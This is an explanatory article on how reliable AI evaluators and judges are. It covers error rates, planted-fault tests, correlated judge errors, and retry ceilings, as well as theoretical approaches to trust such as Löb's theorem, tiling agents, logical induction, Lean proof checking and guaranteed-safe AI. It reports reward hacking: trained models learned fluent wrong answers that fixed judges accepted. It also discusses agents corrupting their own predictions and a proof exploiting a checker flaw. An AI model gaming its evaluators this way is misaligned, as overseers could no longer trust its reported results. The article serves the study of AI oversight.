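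An agent could also form its own moral judgments. In one design, the designer supplies only a starting evaluation of possible situations. The agent learns how the world works, and learns to reason by trying out mental operations and keeping the useful ones. It can then revise the starting evaluation, as a philosopher might change her behavior after studying ethics. This design is attractive because people's present values may be wrong. An agent that could not question the standards of 1500, for example, might have approved of burning witches.

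But an agent that can revise its standard won't necessarily improve it. The result depends on the starting evaluation, what the agent experiences and how it learns to reason, and a mistake in any of these could carry over into its morality. This design also gives up the protection that Russell and Norvig sought from a fixed standard. If the agent came to disagree with its owner about what was good, the owner couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether the agent had discovered something or gone wrong.

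## How to measure whether an evaluator is reliable

Once people have defined a bad outcome, they can test how often an evaluator judges outcomes correctly. The evaluator's miss rate is the share of bad outcomes it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good outcomes it flags. Research on AI judges usually counts success as the "positive" result, so a "false positive" in that literature is a miss here.

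Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of bad outcomes and flags 5% of good ones, and 1 outcome in 100 is bad. Out of 10,000 outcomes, it would give these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%, because good outcomes are much more common than bad ones. A pass is more informative, since only about 1 in 940 passed outcomes is bad, compared with 1 in 100 of all outcomes. If 1 outcome in 10 were bad, 67% of the same evaluator's alarms would be correct, but 1 in 87 passed outcomes would be bad.

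Overall accuracy is misleading here, as in the vault example. An evaluator that passed everything would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for this one.

Some evaluators give a probability instead of a verdict. They are calibrated if their probabilities match how often outcomes are good, so that 80% of the outcomes they rate 80% likely to be good are good. Calibration helps an owner decide when to inspect an outcome. If an inspection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20 whenever the outcome is bad, it is worth inspecting any outcome with more than a 5% chance of being bad. But an evaluator that rated every outcome in the table 99% likely to be good would be perfectly calibrated and wouldn't help anyone find the bad ones.

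### Comparing verdicts with the truth

The most direct way to test an evaluator is to take a random sample of outcomes, determine whether each one was a success without relying on the evaluator or the decision-maker, and count the evaluator's errors. The sample must include outcomes that the evaluator passed, because checking only the ones it flagged would reveal false alarms but not the failures it missed.

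For many tasks, the best available standard is human judgment, and people disagree. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students label 931 recordings of AI agents doing tasks on a phone. Two students who labelled the same recording agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, and the students resolved disagreements by discussion.

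The information given to the human experts also matters. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts exactly the information its judge had and hid the judge's verdicts from them. That is a fair test of whether the judge reads the evidence as an expert would, but it can't reveal an error that comes from the evidence itself, such as a picture of a diamond in front of a camera. Sometimes the reference labels come partly from another model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 directories of code, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39.

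Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly all outcomes are good. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The evaluator in the table agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but chance alone would give 93%, so its kappa is only 0.25.

A fair test also needs cases that nobody used to design the evaluator. Rajasekaran tuned Anthropic's evaluator on its own logs, so a good score on those logs would be weak evidence of how well it judges new work. In programming, the held-out cases can be extra tests. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests that the programmer doesn't see. If a program passes the original tests but fails the hidden ones, the original tests missed an error. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked programs from many language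 models this way in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong.

### Planting errors

When failures are rare, random checks must cover many outcomes to find the ones the evaluator missed. In the example above, someone who rechecked 300 passed outcomes would have a 73% chance of finding no misses. Testers can instead create failures and see how many the evaluator catches. For example, the shop owner might remove ten units from the stockroom without telling the auditor.

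If an evaluator catches all 300 failures planted in a test, this shows only that its miss rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. An evaluator with miss rate m catches all n planted failures with probability (1 − m)ⁿ if the failures are independent, which is 4.9% for m = 1% and n = 300. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 planted failures with no misses.

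Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used planted errors to test judges of a simulated customer-support agent. The method has four steps:

1. A script handles a request correctly, which produces a clean run.
2. A program changes one step, for instance by issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible, and replays the run.
3. The judge evaluates the faulty run and the clean run separately.
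4. The tester subtracts the share of clean runs flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate was essential. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that didn't change the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it hadn't detected the faults. A smaller judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, which gave it a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

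When the first judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 faults of those four types and flagged none of 100 clean runs. But Mohammadi warns that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, barely more than half of the judge's alarms might be correct.

The same judge caught only 9 of 50 faults in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. It caught all 8 that used the same sentence about a voucher but only 1 of the 42 that used other sentences, so a test with only the voucher sentence would have given it a perfect score.

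Real failures can also differ from planted ones. Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 requests, and a rule-based checker found failures in 13 of them. In all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught 6 of these, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

### Agreement among evaluators

Testers who have no true verdicts sometimes compare evaluators with one another. If two evaluators have the same accuracy a and make independent errors, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

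a² + (1 − a)².

If two evaluators give pass-or-fail verdicts, are equally accurate and make errors independently, 82% agreement implies that each is right 90% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. If they are instead both wrong on 20% of cases and each is wrong alone on another 9%, they still agree 82% of the time, but each is right only 71% of the time.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most strongly correlated among the more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

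*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating reliability from agreement usually assume independent errors, so they fail when models share mistakes. Looking for contradictions in the models' answers can expose some shared errors, but not a mistaken belief that the models hold consistently.

Asking one evaluator several times has the same weakness. In Mohammadi's test, taking a majority vote over three verdicts from the same judge tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge had missed the problem all three times. Disagreement is more useful because at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, and a person can check which.

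### Correcting a cheap evaluator

Often the aim is to estimate how frequently an agent succeeds, without needing a correct verdict on each attempt. An evaluator's errors then matter less if the tester knows how common they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both error rates on a sample that people have also labelled. If the evaluator passes a share P of all outcomes, then

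true success rate = (P − m) / (1 − f − m),

where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, an evaluator that passes 78% of an agent's work implies a true success rate of 0.68 / 0.85 = 80%.

The evaluator's error rates may differ from one agent to another. Suppose a second agent succeeds only 70% of the time but writes more persuasive failures, so the evaluator misses 40% of them. The evaluator then passes 78.5% of the second agent's work. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives an estimated success rate of 81%, so the worse agent seems slightly better. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that researchers need to justify using one set of error rates for several models.

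A related method corrects the judge's pass rate by its average error on answers that people have checked. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers, and people check another 200 that the judge has also scored. If the judge passed 82% of the 200 but only 75% were correct, its pass rate was 7 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 7 = 73%. Although the 10,000 verdicts make the 80% precise, the corrected estimate is less precise because the 7-point correction comes from only 200 answers.

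### Why a judge may save only half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, such corrections can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

Their proof has two parts. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that cheap verdicts can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most

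1 / (1 − ρ²).

A weighted version of the correction just described is the best possible unbiased method, so a cleverer formula wouldn't help.

The other part shows that ρ² can be at most one half, and the multiplier at most 2, when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly. The judge's verdicts can add only so much because its mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to count. The judge does best when it flags every wrong answer and all its errors are false alarms. In that case, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes ten errors, the judge flags 20 answers, of which 10 are wrong and 10 are right. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 true labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as at most 180 true labels alone.

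A judge that passes all 100 outcomes when ten are failures agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it might reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart.

The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the tester picks the answers to label at random, and that the estimate uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for this method of correction.

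A judge can increase the effective number of labels by more when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model it judges, it can at most quadruple that number. In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the effective number of labels only when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. The increase was often much smaller.

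### Retrying until the evaluator accepts

An agent can use an imperfect evaluator to improve its success rate by trying again whenever the evaluator rejects its work. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.3, and the evaluator accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. On each attempt, it accepts a right answer with probability 0.30 and a wrong one with probability 0.07. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the probability of ending up with a right answer within N attempts as

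(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where a is the probability of accepting a right answer on one attempt and s is the probability of accepting any answer. Here a = 0.30 and s = 0.37, so the success rate is 30% with one attempt, 61% with three and 80% with ten. It can never exceed 0.30 / 0.37 = 81%. The evaluator's misses set that ceiling, and no amount of computing raises it. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof has no such ceiling.

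Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes retrying less attractive. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of incorrect ones. These figures give the following chances that the agent stops at each attempt:

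| Attempt | Stops with a correct program | Stops with an incorrect program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Any, with no limit | 71.6% | 28.4% |

The agent soon finishes the easy tasks, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the agent should stop after one.

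Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Those models are old now, but retries have the same kind of limit whenever an evaluator sometimes accepts bad work. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where human experts more often found an accepted answer wrong when the model had needed more attempts to get it past the checker. Language-model judges underestimated how often accepted answers were wrong.

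Asking the evaluator to check each answer several times can even increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose it accepts right answers 95% of the time. It also accepts a particular tenth of the wrong answers 90% of the time and always rejects the rest. A majority vote over three checks raises the acceptance rate from 95% to 99.3% for right answers and from 9% to 9.7% for wrong ones. The rate rises proportionally more for wrong answers, so they make up a larger share of what the evaluator accepts.

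### How reliable are current judges of agents?

Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five language models on their phone recordings. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The best result came from a simple method that showed 48 screenshots from each recording to Gemini 3 Flash. More elaborate methods didn't consistently do better.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate web pages and desktop computers. The judge writes criteria before seeing the agent's work, then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It marked 1% to 8% of failed runs as successful, while two earlier judges did so for at least 22% and 45%. It also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The earlier judges used older language models, though the researchers attribute the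 improvement to the new judge's design.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores the application itself and can decline to give a verdict. The table compares this judge with one that only looks at images and with a vote among the six methods of Wang and colleagues. All of them use GPT-5-mini.

| Evaluator and tasks | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image judge, phone tasks | 15% | 30% |
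| *VeriCUA*, phone tasks | 8% | 12% |
| Image judge, desktop tasks | 28% | 25% |
| *VeriCUA*, desktop tasks | 14% | 29% |
| At least 3 of 6 votes for success, phone tasks | 12% | 7% |
| At least 5 of 6 votes for success, phone tasks | 4% | 33% |

The rates for the votes, calculated from the published precision and recall, show how an owner can trade one kind of error for the other without changing the evaluator. *VeriCUA* gave a verdict on 82% of phone tasks and was right about 95% of those. A person could review the remaining 18%.

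AgentRewardBench tests judges on web-agent runs labelled by experts. In the original 2025 tests, no judge had more than 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each one passed were failures. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the runs, and most reached 77% to 89% precision, partly by being so strict that they also rejected 35% to 65% of successful runs. The newer judges were good at detecting agents that repeated themselves but poor at detecting unintended side effects.

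Agreement is higher when the criteria are explicit. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge given a list of criteria for each task agreed with people on 97 of 100 phone-agent runs (kappa = 0.94).

### When the rates stop applying

An evaluator's miss rate is an average over the kinds of failure in the test, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose 90% of an agent's failures are obvious and the evaluator catches 99% of them, while the other 10% are persuasive and it catches only 10% of those. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%. If the agent learns to avoid obvious failures, and 90% of those that remain are persuasive, the same evaluator's miss rate rises to about 81%.

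Choosing the highest-scoring of many plans has this effect, and so does training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using another model's approval as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are results for the smaller of the two models:

| Judge | Miss rate before training | Miss rate late in training | Model's accuracy before and after |
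|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |

The judges' parameters stayed fixed throughout. The wrong answers they accepted were often fluent. In one, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Stronger judges missed fewer wrong answers, but even the strongest missed about half of them by the end. These were small models, so the exact rates may not apply to larger ones.

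When an evaluator supplies the reward, passing failures seems to matter more than rejecting successes. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a phone agent, each with a different judge, and both judges were 88.8% accurate. The agent whose judge passed fewer failures completed 42.6% of the easier tasks at its best, compared with 39.9% for the other. The difference is small, and on the full set of tasks the two agents did equally well at the end of training. An agent trained with a rule-based checker completed 54.6%.

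The rates can also change without any pressure from the agent. When Mohammadi ran the same judge with the same instructions on a newer version of its hosting software, it flagged 20–26% of unchanged replies, down from 34–76%. Anyone who relies on these rates therefore has to measure them again when the agent, its tasks or the evaluator's software changes.

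## How an evaluator could be trusted without an endless chain of checks

Every test of an evaluator relies on something the tester already trusts, such as an expert's labels or a rule-based checker. But experts and people who write rules make mistakes too. If an evaluator needs checking because it might be wrong, so does whatever checks it, and so on without end.

The main difficulty with such a chain is justifying trust in its last level, which somebody has to accept without a further check. The added work can be small. Suppose an evaluator judges 10,000 of the shop's decisions, an auditor rechecks a tenth of those verdicts, an accountant rechecks a tenth of the auditor's, and the owner rechecks a tenth of the accountant's. The three extra levels add only 1,110 checks. But if the owner is wrong about what a missed sale costs, every level below will enforce the mistake.

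### Why a system can't prove itself sound

One idea is to have the evaluator prove its own reliability. For example, an evaluator might approve an action only when it can prove, from fixed axioms and rules, that the action is safe. If it could also prove that everything it proves is true, it would not need another evaluator to check it.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in this system" and ⊢ for "the system proves". For any consistent system strong enough to reason about its own proofs,

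if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

The system can prove □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true") only when it can prove φ. The argument starts from the assumption that the system proves □φ → φ, and uses a self-referential sentence ψ that means "if ψ has a proof, then φ is true".

1. If ψ had a proof, the system could also prove that ψ has a proof. Together these would give it a proof of φ.
2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves that if ψ has a proof, φ has one too.
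3. By assumption, it also proves that if φ has a proof, φ is true. So it proves that if ψ has a proof, φ is true.
4. But that is ψ, so the system has now proved ψ.
5. By step 1, it can prove φ.

A system that proved its own soundness for every statement, including "0 = 1", would also prove that 0 = 1, which would make its proofs worthless. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, but then something else has to establish that the stronger one is sound.

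Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for a machine that builds its own successor. They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, a repeating pattern they called tiling. Suppose the shop's agent places only orders that it can prove won't bankrupt the shop, and it is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out all the successor's orders in advance because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe. The agent therefore needs a general argument that the successor's orders will be safe because it will place only orders it has proved safe.

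The last step of that argument goes from "there is a proof" to "it is true", and by Löb's theorem the agent can't in general take that step for its own system. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

### Settling for confidence

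People usually trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner with similar confidence. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and it revises those probabilities every day. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. If a price swung between 30 and 70 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle.

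*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones long before he could prove them. A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future beliefs, in that its present probability for a statement approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

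That isn't enough for trust, though. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%. It expects to learn the answer tomorrow and get it backwards, ending up at 0% if the statement is true and 100% if it is false. Its expected future probability is still 50%, but it has no confidence in its future judgment. A better definition of trust is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, approximately". If the reasoner found out that it would later give φ more than 80%, it would give φ at least about 80% now.

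Even this rule has an exception, the sentence "tomorrow at ten, you will give this sentence a probability below 80%". Anyone who learns that the probability will be above 80% knows that the sentence is false, so they should now give it a probability close to 0. Logical inductors avoid this paradox by satisfying a slightly blurred version of the rule, in which the condition takes effect gradually as the later probability passes the threshold p.

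These guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs because a separate process keeps proving and refuting statements, so bad traders lose money. An evaluator judging whether a heart operation was worth the risk has no comparable process to settle the question.

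### Trust between versions of an agent

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returned to tiling with agents that maximize expected utility instead of looking for proofs. It defines one version of an agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. The same idea applies between people and machines, so an owner can ask whether they would have any reason to want the shop's agent to be different.

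Updateless decision theory recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. An agent that chooses all its responses together in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But this agent makes only one decision, so it doesn't have to trust any later version of itself, whereas a realistic agent has to trust later versions whose choices it can't yet predict.

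An agent that chooses one response at a time may have a good reason to change itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice will be red with probability q, pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars and pressing red is worth 5q dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is above two-thirds, although it would earn more by reprogramming itself to always press green.

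Demski and colleagues assume that the agent faces no such traps and that each self-modification can change only one response. With some further assumptions, they prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule its later versions will follow and not what they will choose.

They acknowledge that one of these assumptions is rather strong. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, which is like knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. If the agent underestimates that value by at most ε, modifying itself can look at most ε better than not doing so. The agent must still learn to make this error shrink to zero.

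Even a fully realistic theorem of this kind would show only that the agent is stable. An agent whose evaluator counted a missing unit as a loss of 2 instead of 4 might trust its successors completely because they would make the same mistake.

### A part the agent can't change

Another way to end the chain is to choose one part of the system, make it as good as possible, and keep the rest of the system from interfering with it. The computer scientist John Holland's early work on learning shows why this might be necessary. His systems consisted of many small rules. When a rule produced a good result, it received credit and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. But some rules became parasites, which accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything.

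Demski has argued that learning to act seems to need a protected part that makes predictions. If an agent forecasts 10 customers for a shop and 20 come, the error shows which way to change the forecast. The result of an action doesn't show as clearly how to change the action, because the agent doesn't see what the alternatives would have produced. It therefore uses its predictions to work out which actions were good. If the part that chooses actions could also alter the predictions, it could make its own choices look better than they were.

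But Demski also sees a problem with this arrangement. The agent as a whole tries to get what it wants, while the protected part tries only to be accurate. A capable agent might notice the difference and build a successor without the protected part, in which case the design wouldn't tile. Complete protection would also be impractical. A forecaster should spend most of its effort on the products that matter most to the shop, but it can't know which those are unless the agent's aims influence it, and that influence gives the agent a way to corrupt the forecasts.

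One reader replied that people can treat their beliefs like a pocket calculator, which is useful to its owner without sharing the owner's goals. Anyone with a goal has a reason to keep the calculator accurate. Hibbard's agent behaved similarly when it left the delusion box alone because it needed to keep track of a switch.

Demski agreed that the protected part needn't be a second agent with its own plans and could be simple machinery that corrects its errors without looking ahead. People seem to be protected in a messier way, since their wishes bias their beliefs but they can't believe whatever they like. A predictor with information about the planner's goals can also adjust for them, as a customer discounts a salesman's enthusiasm. These replies make a protected part more plausible, but they don't show how to correct mistakes its designers built into it.

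### Feedback that can be wrong at every level

Demski's *Learning Normativity* proposes that machines learn how to behave in a way similar to how children learn English. Children learn from people who make mistakes and teachers whose rules have exceptions. No book or speaker defines correct English perfectly, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some people end up writing better than their teachers. The system would likewise treat every piece of feedback as evidence that might later turn out to be wrong, rather than protect a final standard.

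For example, suppose the shop's evaluator starts with a 50% probability that a new window sign is good. The owner is four times as likely to approve of a good sign as a bad one, so the owner's approval raises the probability to 80%. If customers then complain, and such complaints are eight times as likely with a bad sign as with a good one, the odds that the sign is good fall from 4:1 to 1:2, or a probability of 33%. If the evaluator had treated the owner's approval as proof that the sign was good, no number of complaints could have lowered the probability.

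The system should also be able to revise how it interprets feedback. It might learn that the owner rates less carefully just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. But learning how to interpret feedback requires a standard, and learning that standard requires another. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* notes that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of these levels, so what the system learns at one level has to help it at the others.

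Demski wants people to be able to criticize both the system's answers and how it reached them. Their criticism must apply to the whole system, because a separate supervisor that applied it to every part except itself would be a new unchecked evaluator.

The proposed design uses "quantilizers". A quantilizer takes plans from a fairly safe source, such as imitations of human behaviour, ranks them by score, and chooses at random from, say, the top 10%. In the earlier example where one plan in a thousand was a trick, picking the best of 10,000 plans almost always meant picking a trick. A quantilizer would pick one about 1% of the time. Its choices would be worth about 1.2 on average, and searching through more plans wouldn't make them worse.

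In Demski's full design, quantilizers also choose the scoring rule, the source of safe plans and the percentage. Further quantilizers choose the inputs to those choices, and so on until another level would make no difference. People could then give feedback on any level, and that feedback would affect the other levels.

Demski points out two serious flaws. The system can't reinterpret feedback after using it to update, and harmful components at the start could select dangerous successors that look innocent and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to remove. People would therefore still have to trust the starting point. They would also need to understand the system's reasoning, including its reasoning about how to learn, well enough to criticize it.

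### A small program that checks proofs

People can often check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever found it. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether the proof came from a professor or an untrustworthy language model. The kernel can check a proof mechanically even though finding it may have taken enormous ability. Because the kernel is small, people can inspect it or write another checker to compare with it.

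In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had produced it with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it came as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No team of referees could have read that in a reasonable time, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

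1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully and got the same proof file.
3. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several checkers accepted the proof, including some that outside developers had written in different programming languages.

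At about the same time, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis appeared, written in the ordinary way. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If they had found none, mathematicians would still have wondered whether those readers had missed something.

The extra checkers are useful because proof-checking software can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a very short program that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is true, but the program exploited a flaw instead of proving it. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and here the list included one that required trusting Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Trail of Bits recommends checking these lists and developing more independent kernels.

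The chain of checks still ends with something people accept without proof. They can prove that a checker follows Lean's rules, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that Lean can't prove that its own rules are consistent unless they are inconsistent. People trust those rules because they are few and many experts have examined them.

A checker also can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, lists three ways a statement can go wrong, each of which could happen in the shop:

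- The statement may be vacuous because its conditions can never hold. Someone could prove that the shop never loses money in a week when demand is both 10 and 20.
- It may cover less than its author claims. A proof that a small order wastes nothing might apply only to weeks when demand is 10.
- It may be too loose, so that the proved result isn't true of the real thing. If the definition of cost left out missing units, someone could prove that ordering nothing costs nothing.

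The proof checker Lean can verify a proof, so people don't have to trust the prover, but they still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they mean. This is feasible for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short enough to state formally and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of what makes a shop well run, let alone what makes a human life go well. Lean's check also doesn't explain why the statement is true. According to Torres, Terence Tao places the Riemann proof at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean.

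### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a three-part framework for proving claims about how AI systems affect the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check that proof.

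Suppose the specification requires the shop's average weekly cost to be at most 10. With the usual forecast of demand, an order for 20 units costs 7 on average, so the verifier can prove that the order is acceptable. Then a street festival changes demand to 10 units in half of the weeks, 20 in 30% and 30 in the other 20%. The true average cost becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 13, which is over the limit even though the proof is still valid for the forecast it used.

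The framework's main advantage is that people can examine the assumptions before the system acts. This is most promising for machines that engineers understand well, such as lifts. Writing an accurate model of a living cell or a city seems much harder, and some of the worst harms people fear from AI would happen in settings like these.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of that proposal, wants a machine to learn the world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals in the world. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a safeguard would block the action if it was too high. An evaluator without goals would have no motive to give a false verdict, which would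 remove one reason to distrust it. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

Such an evaluator could still be mistaken about the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to limit the risk when several theories fit the evidence. Its method looks for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic. In a simplified example, an evaluator gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and they put the risk of harm from an action at 1%, 40% and 90% respectively. The weighted average is about 15%. A cautious evaluator might instead report 40%, the highest risk predicted by any theory with a probability of at least 10%. That is a valid upper limit if either of the first two theories is true, but if the third is true, the real risk is 90%.

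The guarantee therefore depends on the evaluator giving significant weight to the true theory, or one close enough to it. Including more theories makes this more likely but also makes the evaluator block more harmless actions. A real system would have to approximate these calculations with neural networks, which could introduce further errors.

An evaluator without goals can also affect the world through its answers. If it forecast a shortage and customers believed it, they might buy extra and cause one.
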